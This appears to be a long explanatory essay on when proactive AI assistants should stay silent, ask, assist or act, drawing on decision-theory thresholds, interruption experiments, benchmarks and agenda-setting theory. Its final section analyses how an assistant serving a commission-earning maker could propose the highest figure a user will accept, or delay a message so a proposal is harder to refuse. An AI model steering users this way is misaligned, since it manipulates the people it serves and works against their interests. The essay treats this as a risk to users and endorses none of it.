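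The deletion also changes the purpose of the questions. An assistant that may act asks to find something out. At *p* = 0.95, a correct answer would raise the average outcome only from 0.95 to 1, while asking subtracts 0.2. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives language-model agents a similar rule, which weighs the expected gain from an answer against the effort of answering. Across four kinds of task, including flight booking, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 utility points when the penalty for asking was high. An agent following this rule wouldn't ask at *p* = 0.95. An assistant without decision authority has to ask for permission, even though the answer will be yes nineteen times out of twenty.

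Whether withholding the assistant's authority to act leaves the user worse off depends mainly on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose the ticket is non-refundable and a wrong change does five times as much harm, so that u(A,¬G) is −4. (This is outside the 0 to 1 scale, but rescaling all the utilities together wouldn't change the thresholds.) The threshold for acting rises to 4.8 / 5, or 0.96. At *p* = 0.95 the assistant would then ask even if it had the authority to act, so the user loses nothing by withholding it.

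Another reason to withhold authority is that the assistant's estimate of *p* may be wrong. If it estimates 0.95 and the true figure is 0.6, acting is worth only 0.6 on average, while asking is still worth 0.8. The value of asking doesn't depend on *p* in this example, so always asking gives the user some protection against the assistant's overconfidence.

### Who sets the utilities

If the user is busy and a needless question is worth 0.5 to them instead of 0.8, the threshold for asking rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

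| Change to the first example | Stays silent | Asks | Acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Below 0.286 | 0.286 to 0.8 | Above 0.8 |
| No authority to act | Below 0.286 | Above 0.286 | Never |
| A needless question is worth 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.714 | Above 0.714 |
| A needless question is worth 0.5, and no authority to act | Below 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Never |
| Every question is worth 0.5 | Below 0.588 | Never | Above 0.588 |
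| Every question is worth 0.5, and no authority to act | Below 0.714 | Above 0.714 | Never |

When the user is busy, an assistant with authority to act responds partly by lowering its threshold for acting from 0.8 to 0.714. If every question is a heavy burden on the user, it stops asking and goes straight from silence to action. An assistant without that authority can only respond by staying silent more often. Trying to spare people questions therefore makes an assistant with authority more likely to act without approval.

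Whoever sets the utilities also determines how often the assistant approaches the user, even if the user keeps every decision. A vendor that earns money from flight changes might set the value of a needless question at 0.95, assuming that users don't mind notifications. The threshold for asking would then fall to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 0.09. If the assistant considers 100 possible messages a day, with values of *p* spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would send about 91 of them, compared with 71 under the original utilities and 50 under the busy user's.

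*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) derives a similar result for an agent that can search for an answer itself before asking a person. How long it searches depends on the fee for submitting a question. The agent asks at once if the fee is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. Other designers cap the number of questions directly, as in the interruption budgets of *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026).

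LookOut came with default utilities, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that a threshold set directly still implies some set of utilities. This applies to any assistant with a fixed cutoff. If *p* is accurate, a cutoff of 0.5 between silence and speaking implies that a needless offer does as much harm as a useful one does good.

### Adding drafts, and a hard limit on action

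Tang and colleagues' survey expands the choice to four modes: stay silent, ask, assist or act. Assisting means offering something the user can reject, such as a suggestion or a draft. Acting means using tools or changing something outside the conversation. LookOut's "action" of filling in an appointment for the user to save would mostly count as assisting under this definition, so Horvitz's own example loses little if the assistant has no authority to act.

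Each additional option adds a line, and the assistant picks the option whose line is highest at the current *p*. Tang and colleagues prove that the best choice can change only where two of the lines cross. Suppose the flight assistant can also fill in the airline's change form and leave the user to press "pay", which is worth 0.95 if the user wants the change and 0.6 if they don't. The assistant would then ask when *p* is between 0.286 and 0.571, prepare the form between 0.571 and 0.923, and act above 0.923. If it has no authority to act, it prepares the form at *p* = 0.95 too, for an expected value of 0.9325. In this example, being able to prepare the form reduces the user's loss from withholding that authority from 0.15 to less than 0.02.

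Tang and colleagues treat missing authorization as a hard limit rather than a penalty, which a large enough expected benefit could outweigh. Their agent first discards every action that its record of permissions doesn't cover and every action with too high a chance of severe harm. It then compares the remaining actions. An agent that doesn't know whether it has permission can't act, but it may still ask.

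They also give silence extra value, because an agent that says nothing now can speak later. The flight assistant loses little by waiting from Monday morning until lunchtime, unless the 6:45 is nearly full. They warn against using a fixed threshold on *p* alone. An offer of a good flight and an offer of a bad one can have the same *p* but deserve different treatment, so the agent should consider what it would say before deciding whether to speak.

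### How often current systems choose well

Accuracy is a misleading score for an assistant that watches a screen all day. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a desktop demo that checks every 15 seconds, or 240 times an hour. Suppose the user needs help at two of those checks, and the assistant catches both but also speaks up at 5% of the others. It would be right about 95% of the time and still interrupt needlessly about twelve times an hour. An assistant that never spoke would be right more than 99% of the time. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting false interventions per hour alongside the usual scores.

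Their survey also found little evidence on whether users benefit. Of the 13 datasets and studies they compare, 11 measure no outcomes for people, and the other two measure only short-term ones. None follows individual users over a long period, and none can show that an assistant's interventions did more good over time than silence would have.

#### Predicting when people turn to AI

One of those datasets, *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang et al., 2026), contains recordings of more than 500 hours of ordinary computer use, mostly by students, with a screenshot every second. The researchers divided the recordings into 28,528 events, and in about a quarter of them (7,222) the person was using a language model. The model being tested receives the previous five minutes of activity and predicts whether the person needs help now. The correct answer is yes for moments when the person turned to a language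 model, and no for similar-looking moments, selected by the researchers, when the person didn't.

The models did poorly. Without extra training or memory, the most accurate was DeepSeek-V3.2, at 64.4%. The published scores imply that the test has about equal numbers of yes and no moments, so always offering help would score about 50%. DeepSeek-V3.2 offered help at 81.1% of the yes moments, but only 60.8% of its offers were correct. If the test is evenly split, the model also offered help at about half of the no moments. GPT-4o-mini offered help at 96.2% of the yes moments, but only 52.7% of its offers were correct. These models were small or ageing by late 2026, so newer ones may well do better.

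A small change in the instructions could greatly shift a model's threshold, even though nobody had revised their view of how much harm an interruption does. When Qwen3-VL-8B was told to reason step by step, the share of yes moments it caught fell from 94.4% to 17.1%. The same change made Llama-3.1-8B offer help almost every time.

Training on real behaviour helped more than careful prompting. Training on 741 real examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 57.3% to 74.0%, while the same number of synthetic examples raised it only to 62.1%. One likely reason is that people use AI in bursts with long gaps between them, whereas a language model choosing when people would use it spread those moments much more evenly.

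A more basic problem is that the labels record when someone asked an AI for help, so the person already knew they wanted it. The user in the flight case hadn't noticed the clash and so would not have asked. *ProAgentBench* would count a warning at that moment as a false alarm, although such warnings are what make a proactive assistant worth having. The survey, three of whose five authors helped build the dataset, criticizes it for using these requests as a measure of need. LookOut's continued learning has the same problem, since it marks an email as relevant if the user then opens the calendar.

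There may also be no single right moment for an assistant to contribute. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) uses real group chats and the participants' own judgments of when an AI should have contributed. It accepts several moments as correct and treats lasting disagreement between participants as real variation.

#### Whether the trigger needs a language model

Liu and colleagues separated deciding whether to speak from writing the message. They built a small model that represents a user's activity as a graph, in which each event connects to the files, applications and web pages involved. For every event, the model estimates whether to offer help and which of those items matter. If the estimate for offering help is at least 0.5, a language model writes the suggestion.

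Liu and colleagues compared this graph-model trigger with eight others on an existing benchmark of desktop activity. Each trigger's score is the chance that it ranks a moment requiring help above one that doesn't, where 0.5 is guessing. The graph model scored 0.738 and took 11 milliseconds per event. The best language-model trigger, a small model trained for the purpose, scored 0.668 and took about four times as long. A version that wrote out a full suggestion before deciding whether to speak scored 0.505 and took almost four seconds. The language-model triggers in this comparison were all small, so it doesn't show whether a leading model would rank moments better.

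They then attached the graph model to 14 language models. False alarms here are the share of suggestions that an automated judge rejected.

| Language model | False alarms alone | With the graph model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.1% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 36.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.3% | 32.5% |

Across all 14, false alarms ranged from 34% to 85% without the graph model and from 32% to 49% with it, so even the best combination made a bad suggestion about one time in three.

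Better timing explains only a small part of the improvement. The graph model raised the average F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed opportunities, by 16.7 points. When Liu and colleagues kept everything else but let the language models speak at every event, the score fell by just 3.2 points. Replacing the relevant files and pages with random ones lowered it by 8.6 points. This fits the survey's point that the value of speaking depends on what the assistant has to say. It probably also reflects the benchmark, in which only about 14% of test events have no acceptable suggestion. An assistant that talks constantly therefore loses few points there, but would do much worse with a user who is disturbed by each interruption.

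The graph model's estimates are also too unreliable to use directly in Horvitz's formulas. On average they differed from the observed rate of need by about 0.34, and a standard correction reduced this to 0.23. The correction doesn't change any choices at a threshold of 0.5, but it can change them at other thresholds. In the flight example, it lowers an estimate of 0.9 to about 0.66, so the assistant would ask before changing the ticket instead of changing it without asking.

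#### Letting users set the limit

Khan, Ali and Huang (2026), in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, built an assistant called SpotMe that chooses between Silence, Ask and Assist. They began with a study in which a researcher secretly played the assistant for 14 people exploring a public dashboard of data on fatal police use of force. The researcher watched their screens, listened to them think aloud and chose when to send a message. Participants took up 38 of the 70 unrequested messages, or 54%. A person with a full view of the situation therefore missed almost half the time, which suggests that some of the false alarms from software come from the difficulty of the task. (Ignoring a message isn't quite the same as judging it bad, so the figures are only loosely comparable.)

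SpotMe runs in the browser. Every 15 seconds it sends the last 30 seconds of screenshots, speech, and mouse and keyboard activity to GPT-5.4, which first looks for something useful to contribute. If the model finds something, it weighs the strength of the evidence, the expected benefit, and the downsides of staying silent and of intervening. These factors correspond closely to the parts of Horvitz's rule, but the model weighs them in words. When someone misreads 35% on a chart as 70%, the evidence is strong and SpotMe corrects them directly. If a short question could clear up an important doubt, SpotMe asks it. Users and developers have no numerical threshold to look up, but a separate panel gives reasons for each intervention and for some of the silences.

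Users can also set a ceiling on what SpotMe does. Under an Ask ceiling, it may ask or stay silent. Under a Silence ceiling, it may only watch and answer direct questions. If GPT-5.4 selects a mode above the ceiling, the software lowers it and records both the selected mode and the permitted one. In terms of Horvitz's graph, the user is choosing a line to delete.

Sixteen people tried SpotMe on the same dashboard for about 90 minutes each. Thirteen rated the timing of its interventions at least 5 out of 7. Khan and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate. Participants were also thinking aloud, which gave SpotMe better evidence than an everyday assistant would have. At the end, seven people chose the Assist ceiling, four chose Ask, two chose Silence, and three said it would depend on the situation. One who chose Assist expected constant questions to become "tedious and annoying" and would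 rather ignore help they didn't need. Several who chose Ask wanted to finish their own thought first.

The Assist mode only puts information on the screen, so none of these people gave SpotMe the authority to spend money or change a booking. Their choices show how much initiative they would accept from it after one session on a researcher's computer. A fixed ceiling also didn't fit what some of them wanted. One participant who chose Silence still wanted SpotMe to speak up if they were "completely misinterpreting the data". A ceiling of Silence blocks that warning however serious the mistake, while Horvitz's rule can allow it by giving silence a very low utility when the mistake is serious.

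## What unrequested interruptions cost people

In the flight example, every question from the assistant lost 0.2 of its value to the interruption. That number was a guess, but several experiments have measured what interruptions do to people. Much of the harm happens before the user answers. To turn down the 6:45 flight, the user has to stop work, read the message and think about Thursday, so being able to refuse doesn't spare them the interruption.

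Interruptions occasionally lead to disaster. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit who were partway through their preflight checklist when an air traffic controller called with new taxiing instructions. The crew never went back to the checklist, took off with the flaps in the wrong position and crashed. Most interruptions do far less harm, and researchers disagree about whether they even slow people down.

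### Time, errors and strain

*On the need for attention-aware systems* (Bailey and Konstan, 2006) tested whether the timing of an interruption matters. Fifty people each did 18 short computer tasks, such as adding four numbers, counting words in a table or filling in a registration form. They also did 12 extra tasks of about 20 seconds, in which they chose a title for a news summary or decided whether to trade some shares. Everyone had the same amount of work, but the extra task covered the screen about halfway through a main task for half the participants and appeared just after they had finished one for the other half.

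| | Extra tasks during main tasks | Extra tasks between main tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors per main task | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Annoyance, from 1 to 25 | 11.40 | 7.29 |
| Rise in anxiety, on a scale from 20 to 80 | 11.72 | 6.28 |

Bailey and Konstan also report that interruptions made people 3% to 27% slower, not counting time spent on the extra task. This figure compares interrupted and uninterrupted tasks within the first group, although their summary describes it as a difference between the two groups. The delay was about one second for a registration form and seven and a half seconds for an addition problem. They found no detectable difference between the two groups in total time on the main tasks, which they attribute to how much people vary in speed.

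The extra errors are more puzzling, because people in the first group made about as many on uninterrupted tasks as on interrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people who expect an interruption hold some of their attention in reserve. They didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, an assistant that often interrupts can cause mistakes even when it is silent.

*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) seems to contradict the finding on speed. Its 48 participants, mostly German students, played a human resources manager and answered three batches of 12 emails. They answered one batch without interruptions. During the other two, a "supervisor" phoned or sent an instant message with a question about every two minutes. The questions were about human resources in one of these batches and about unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order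 for 240 employees.

| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.77 | 20.31 | 20.60 |
| Words per email | 31.49 | 29.17 | 30.16 |
| Average errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress, from 1 to 20 | 6.92 | 9.46 | 9.13 |
| Frustration, from 1 to 20 | 4.73 | 6.63 | 6.48 |
| Effort, from 1 to 20 | 9.50 | 11.04 | 11.52 |

People finished the emails about two minutes sooner when the supervisor kept interrupting. These times exclude the interruptions, so people may not have finished the whole session any earlier. Mark and colleagues think that people who know they will lose time compensate by working faster and writing less. Shorter emails probably explain part of the difference, since with related questions the emails were 7% shorter and took 11% less time.

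The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Bailey and Konstan measured the delay within a single task that took about half a minute, which left people little time to catch up. Mark and colleagues timed a whole batch of emails, so people could have lost a few seconds after each call and made them up later. Mark and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't measure how fast people worked right after an interruption. Emails are also easier to shorten than sums. The error counts aren't directly comparable because Bailey and Konstan counted wrong answers, while Mark and colleagues counted slips such as typos and misspelled names.

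Different instructions probably don't explain the conflict. Bailey and Konstan point out that participants worked at their own pace in an earlier experiment by Zijlstra and colleagues, in which interruptions also made people faster. But Mark and colleagues told their participants to be quick, and interruptions still made them faster.

Both experiments found that interrupted people were under more strain. An employer who measured only how quickly staff answered their email would miss this, and could conclude that an assistant's interruptions were harmless or even useful. Both experiments also required people to deal with each interruption at once. A message that the user can leave unopened should do less harm, though neither experiment can show how much less.

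### The 23-minute figure

*The Challenges of Multitasking* (Mark, 2008) reports on a study that followed 36 people at work for about three days each and timed their activities to the second. They returned to 81.9% of their interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds.

This is the time people took to return to the work, not the time they needed to concentrate again. In between, they worked in an average of 1.92 other "working spheres", Mark's term for projects that each have their own goal, people and resources. Someone who takes a phone call, spends 20 useful minutes on a second project and then returns to the first would be recorded as taking more than 20 minutes to return. In the flight case, the user might spend that time comparing flights, which could be what they wanted to do once they knew about the clash.

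The average also leaves out work that people didn't return to that day. People started 43.6% of the interruptions themselves, for example by leaving their desk or checking their email, which means many of the gaps did not start with an alert.

Participants told Mark that it was hard to get back into their work, but the 23 minutes don't measure that difficulty. Bailey and Konstan's delays of one to eight seconds come closer to measuring it, although their tasks were much simpler than an office project. Resuming a real project probably takes longer than eight seconds, but neither study shows how much longer.

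### Four ways to time an interruption

McFarlane distinguishes four methods for coordinating an interruption. He illustrates them with a person who steers a drone while eight software agents watch for events that could affect its mission. The same methods would work for the flight assistant.

| Method | What the drone's agents do | What the flight assistant could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate | Make the operator stop steering and respond | Fill the screen as soon as it finds the clash |
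| Negotiated | Announce that they have something and let the operator choose when, or whether, to look | Show a small badge that the user can open later |
| Mediated | Go through another program, which judges when to let them interrupt | Send the message to the phone, which holds it until the user's meeting ends |
| Scheduled | Wait for a prearranged time, such as every 15 minutes | Put the clash in a summary at one o'clock |

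He compared the methods in a video game. Thirty-six people moved stretcher-bearers back and forth to catch diplomats jumping from an embassy. Each diplomat had to bounce three times to be safe. Every round lasted four and a half minutes and had 59 jumpers. Meanwhile, players received 80 small matching tasks, in which they picked one of two shapes by colour or form. Each matching task hid the game while the diplomats kept falling.

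With the immediate method, each matching task appeared as soon as it arrived. With the negotiated method, the screen flashed for 0.15 seconds and the player pressed a key when ready. The mediated method counted the diplomats in the air and usually held tasks back until there were few diplomats. The scheduled method showed all waiting tasks every 25 seconds.

| Goal | Best | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- |
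| Saving diplomats | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Doing matching tasks promptly | Immediate | Negotiated and scheduled |
| Finishing all the matching tasks | Immediate and mediated | Negotiated and scheduled |
| Getting matching tasks right | The other three | Immediate |
| Switching between tasks as little as possible | Scheduled | Immediate |

McFarlane recommends negotiation as the best method overall, except where small differences in promptness are critical. His players couldn't pause the game, so a badly timed interruption was unusually harmful, and negotiation might help less with work that people can pause. Seventeen of the 36 players preferred negotiation, but seven preferred the mediated method, six the immediate one and five the scheduled one, and five ranked negotiation last. People tended to save more diplomats with the methods they liked better, which is a good reason to let users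 choose.

Negotiation lets the user decide when to consider a proposal. This is separate from the authority to accept or reject it, and a user can have one without the other. If the flight assistant fills the screen during a presentation and waits for a "yes" or "no", the user decides about the ticket but not about the interruption. If it shows a badge and then changes the ticket at noon regardless, the user can choose when to read about the change but can't prevent it.

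A veto window weakens users' authority over timing even when it leaves them the final say, because they have to look before it closes. They can look at an ordinary approval request whenever they like.

### Whether to interrupt now or wait

McFarlane's mediator used a crude rule based on the number of diplomats in the air. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) had already described a more general rule, which compares the harm of interrupting the user now with the harm of delaying the message.

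The harm of interrupting depends on what the user is doing, which the system has to infer. Their model uses the calendar, the time of day, approaching deadlines, sounds in the office, the program on the screen, and mouse and keyboard activity. From these it estimates the probability of states such as "listening to presentation" or "casual conversation". If an alert costs C(F) when the user is in state F, its expected cost is

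A = Σ *p*(F)·C(F).

The harm of waiting depends on how urgent the message is. The system sorts messages into classes, each of which loses a certain amount of value per hour of delay. Averaging over the classes a message might belong to gives an expected loss per hour, *c*. The user will eventually look at their messages without an alert, after an expected wait of W hours. An alert now saves that wait, so its net value is

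*c*·W − A,

and the system should send it only if this is positive.

Suppose the fare for a later flight rises by an average of $2 an hour, and the user will next check their messages in three hours. An alert now would save $6. If an interruption costs the user the equivalent of $10 during a presentation and $1 during a break, and there is a 70% chance that they are presenting, the expected cost of the alert is 0.7 × $10 + 0.3 × $1 = $7.30, so the assistant should wait. If the flight is nearly full and each hour of delay costs $20, the alert saves $60 and the assistant should send it. But if the user checks their messages every 15 minutes, the alert saves at most $5, even at $20 an hour, and the assistant should wait.

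The rule also gives a reason to bundle messages. Suppose immediate alerts for three messages would save $6, $3 and $2. None is worth a $7.30 alert by itself. One alert containing all three would save $11, so it is worth sending even if the longer reading time raises its cost to $9. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding the values like this can overestimate the benefit, because messages that arrive together may be about the same thing.

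This rule depends on the user eventually finding the message. That happens with email, the case Horvitz and colleagues had in mind, but the user in the flight case doesn't know about the clash and so won't look for a message about it. The assistant can safely wait only if it leaves the information somewhere the user will see it in time, such as at the top of Monday's calendar.

A second problem is that the rule counts only the disturbance each alert causes at that moment. If Bailey and Konstan are right that people make more mistakes just because they expect to be interrupted, some of the harm comes from the assistant's overall pattern of interruptions. Each alert could then pass the test even though the alerts together do the user more harm than good.

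Bailey and Konstan propose a simpler approach that needs less information about the user. The program holds a message until the user finishes a task, up to a time limit. In their experiment, this delayed messages by only a few seconds. But the program has to recognize when a task has ended, which is much easier with a registration form than with a report that someone writes over three days.

### Limiting the number of questions

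Another approach caps how often the assistant can ask questions, without trying to work out what the user is doing. *Ask Less, Ask Better*, published in October 2026, tested these caps on eight language models handling customer-service tasks, such as exchanging an order or finding a product. A separate model played the customer, starting with a vague request and revealing its preferences only when asked.

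An "interruption budget" limited each agent to one, two or three optional questions per task. Once the agent had used them up, it had to continue without asking. The researchers also gave every question a price:

price = 1 + reading effort + avoidability.

A language model scores each of the last two terms from 0 to 1. A clear question about something only the user knows gets a total score close to 1, while a confusing question about something the user has already said can score almost 3. For example, asking a customer to confirm their only order is avoidable, but proposing a replacement that only they can approve is not.

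To check these burden scores, two human annotators read pairs of conversations and chose the more tiring one in each pair. When both conversations had the same number of questions, they picked the one with the higher total score 75% of the time, excluding ties. When the numbers differed, they picked the one with more questions only 62.5% of the time. The number of questions alone is a fairly weak guide to how tiring a conversation is.

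| Questions allowed | Reduction in total price | Task score kept | Benefit of asking kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The last two columns give quite different impressions. Agents with no limit scored an average of 49.4 out of 100, and the published figures imply that agents that asked nothing would still score about 35. Asking questions therefore added only about 14 points, and a budget of one question lost half of that gain. Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on the user. With a budget of three, each unit of burden avoided lowered the score by about 1.8 points, so that budget suits people who would give up more than 1.8 points to avoid one unit of burden.

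Simply telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the total price by only 16%.

The researchers also tested whether an agent could choose better questions within the same budget by first checking each one against a record of what the user had already said. This reduced the total price by a further 12.7%, but mostly because the agent asked less often, which any agent could do. At equal price, the checking agent's task score was only 0.2 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero. At an equal number of questions, the language model used for scoring rated its questions 1.8 points higher out of 100. The record mattered, because an agent that reviewed its questions without one did slightly worse than an agent that didn't review them at all.

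The choice of model made a much larger difference. On telecom support, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Setting the same question limit for every assistant would therefore be a poor policy. The models that asked well did best with two or three questions, and the others with one.

These results apply only partly to a proactive assistant. The simulated customers had requested the service and were already in the conversation, so the questions didn't interrupt other work. The penalty for asking depends on the question, not on whether the user is on a break or giving a presentation. The annotators read the conversations afterwards and didn't have to answer the questions themselves.

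### Reactions to unrequested help

Even a well-timed offer can be unwelcome because of what it implies about the user. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 full-time workers in the United States to imagine preparing a client presentation. Some read that they had asked ChatGPT or a colleague for help, and others that ChatGPT or a colleague had offered it unprompted. Participants rated how threatening the help felt, using statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence".

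Unrequested help felt more threatening than requested help, whether it came from the colleague or ChatGPT. The average threat rose from 1.83 to 2.83 for the colleague and from 2.37 to 2.70 for ChatGPT. The increase was smaller for ChatGPT because its requested help already felt more threatening than the colleague's.

A second experiment, with 571 workers, comes closer to separating initiative from decision authority. An AI add-on for PowerPoint either helped on request, offered help and waited for an answer, or produced a draft without asking.

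| | Threat | Willingness to accept the help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user asked for help | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| The add-on offered and waited | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| The add-on produced a draft unprompted | 2.84 | 5.08 |

Waiting for permission didn't make the help feel less threatening. The small difference between the last two rows could easily be chance, but both threat ratings were clearly higher than when people had asked for help. People seem to have reacted to the offer itself, and being able to decline it afterward didn't change what it implied.

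The effect is fairly small, since the type of help explained only about 2% of the variation in how threatened participants felt. Participants were also imagining a single encounter, and they might stop minding after a month with a useful assistant. Harari and Amir chose a presentation partly because it makes people think about their own competence, so a message about a calendar clash would probably be less insulting. The add-on that didn't wait only produced a draft, which people could throw away. They would probably have reacted quite differently if it had sent the presentation to the client.

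Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable reaction to help that starts by itself in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*. They gave 66 people a series of Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a grid to let a red one out. One group had no help. A second could press a button to have the AI make some moves. A third chose, before each puzzle, how many seconds of inactivity would trigger the AI and how many moves it would make. Each puzzle started with a $3 budget, which fell by one cent a second and five cents for every AI move. Participants received their average remaining budget as a bonus.

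The button and timer groups performed about equally well. The timer group rated the AI as more helpful, at 5.0 out of 7 against 4.1, but this difference was statistically significant only after Luo and colleagues adjusted for how often people used the help or how far they got in the puzzles. Four of their 15 adjusted comparisons were significant, so the evidence for a real preference is weak. People with no help got about as far in the puzzles as either group, and kept more of their money than the timer group did.

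The timer's help may not count as unrequested, because the user chose both the trigger and the amount in advance. The AI had some decision authority, since it moved the cars without asking, but the user could stop it. People seem to have been comfortable with this, perhaps because they had set the terms themselves. One participant said the help felt like "a gentle nudge rather than taking over completely". Among people who had no help, most who planned their moves said they would rather ask for it, while just over half of those who worked by trial and error wanted it to appear after failed attempts. Luo and colleagues don't report how people would react to an AI that chose when to help.

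An experiment with service robots by Peng and colleagues in 2019 suggests that people prefer a moderate amount of proactivity. As Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026) describe it in *The New Social Image*, the experiment compared three versions of a robot that helped people make a decision. The least proactive robot assumed nothing and made people spell out what they needed. The middle one guessed their needs and let them check the guess. The most proactive one made strong assumptions, then suggested something suitable or went ahead and did it. People found the last robot inappropriate because it intruded on their decision. They preferred the middle one, which narrowed the options while keeping them involved.

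This seems to conflict with Harari and Amir, who found no benefit from waiting for the user's agreement. The results may differ because the two experiments measured different things. A person might like being able to check a robot's guess and still feel slightly insulted by an offer to help with their own work. The most proactive robot also combined unrequested suggestions with unapproved actions, so it is hard to tell which of the two people objected to.

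In an experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, 50 people watched videos of a team meeting and rated how working with an AI would affect people's jobs. A less proactive AI generally led to a stronger sense of owning the work, a more meaningful job and a better mood. But they cite a study by Whittaker and colleagues in which people preferred more proactive robot characters because they seemed energetic and upbeat. People don't dislike initiative in general, and their reaction probably depends a lot on whether the help is with something they take pride in doing themselves.

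### Approval requests are interruptions too

An assistant without decision authority has to ask before every action, even a trivial one. Suppose filing a receipt is worth 5 cents to the user, and a request for approval takes 30 cents' worth of their attention. Asking leaves the user 25 cents worse off per receipt, so the assistant does better to leave the receipts unfiled, even if it is certain the user would say yes.

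Bundling requests helps. If the assistant saves 20 receipts for a single request on Friday, and that request costs the user 60 cents, the user gains 40 cents overall. The user can still refuse any of the 20, but may well approve the whole list without reading it because so little is at stake.

An interruption budget doesn't remove this problem. *Ask Less, Ask Better* doesn't count mandatory confirmations towards its budgets, so if every action needs a confirmation, the number of interruptions has no limit. A stricter budget could count them, but an assistant that needs approval for everything would have to stop when the budget ran out, whereas an agent in that experiment could continue the task without asking more questions. With a budget of three requests a day and 30 things to do, the assistant would leave at least 27 undone unless it bundled its requests.

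The user could instead approve a whole category in advance, for example by telling the assistant to file any receipt under $50. As with the timer in the puzzle experiment, the user sets the terms once and the assistant then acts without asking. This removes most of the interruptions, but it leaves the assistant to decide each case, including any receipt the user would have wanted to question.

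## Choosing which matters and options reach the user

An assistant that keeps its interruptions bearable has to leave most things out. It might notice fifty things in a day, mention four of them and show one or two options for each. The user decides on everything that reaches them, but has little say in what does. Political scientists call this kind of influence agenda-setting: affecting an outcome by controlling which matters and options come up for decision, and in what sequence. They worked out much of how it operates by studying committees and referendums. (How an assistant words, orders or preselects the options it does show is a separate kind of influence.)

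### Proposals the user can only accept or refuse

In many American school districts, a school board or superintendent proposes a budget that needs voters' approval, and nobody else can put a rival figure on the ballot. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled how much the "agenda setter", whoever writes the proposal, can gain from this arrangement. They assumed the setter wants the largest budget that will pass. This need not be selfish, since a superintendent may sincerely think more spending on schools is good for the town.

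How much the setter can get depends on the status quo, which is what happens if the voters refuse. The same applies to a single user. Suppose a shopkeeper spends $40 a month on online advertising and would ideally spend $100. An assistant manages the advertising, and its maker earns a commission, so the assistant proposes the highest figure the shopkeeper will accept. If the shopkeeper judges every figure by its distance from $100, then $160 is as good as $40, because both are $60 away. The shopkeeper will therefore accept anything up to $160. If the shopkeeper already spent $70, the limit would be $130. For an ideal of *x* and a status quo of *q* below it, the limit is 2*x* − *q*.

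| Current spending | What the assistant proposes | Distance from the ideal afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $200 | $100 |
| $40 | $160 | $60 |
| $70 | $130 | $30 |
| $100 | Nothing | $0 |
| $120 | Nothing | $20 |

The right to refuse does protect the shopkeeper here, since they never end up worse off than if they had said no. But moving from $40 to $100 would have made them much better off, and at $160 they get none of that gain. (If they refuse whenever two figures are equally good, the assistant can propose $159 instead.)

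A shopkeeper who can reply "make it $100" gets $100. Decision authority includes the right to change a proposal as well as to refuse it, and in this example the right to change it is worth far more. An interface with only "yes" and "no" buttons removes that right, even though the user still approves every action.

Competition would also help. If a second assistant offered to run the advertising for $130, the shopkeeper would prefer that offer to the first one's $160, and the two could keep undercutting each other until one offered $100. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition between setters would remove all their power in politics. Competition would probably work less well if both assistants had the same blind spots.

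#### Why a bad fallback gives the assistant more power

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. If a new bridge is worth building at all, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would choose its size without regard to the state of the old one. In their model, the worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the department can get voters to approve.

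This leads to a result they call "seemingly perverse": most voters may be better off if the setter can raise some tax without asking them. If the setter needs approval for every dollar, refusing leaves voters with no service at all, so they will accept a very large budget. The shopkeeper's case works the same way. If the shopkeeper lets the assistant raise spending from $40 to $70 without asking, the most it can then get them to approve is $130 instead of $160. The shopkeeper approves less of what the assistant does but ends up $30 closer to what they want.

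A more direct solution is for the user to choose the fallback. The shopkeeper could set a standing budget of $100, which leaves the assistant nothing to gain from a proposal. In the flight case, the user could tell the assistant to ask the colleague to move a meeting that clashes with a flight before proposing anything else.

In the model, the law fixes the status quo, so the setter cannot change it. An assistant has more power than the setter because it chooses when to speak. On Monday, the user can refuse the 6:45 flight at little risk because there is still time to write to the colleague or look at other airlines. If the assistant first mentions the clash at one o'clock on Thursday, refusing the 6:45 probably means missing either the meeting or the plane, so the user would accept a much worse flight than on Monday. Waiting can be considerate when the user is busy, but it also makes the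 proposal harder to refuse.

#### What the model assumes

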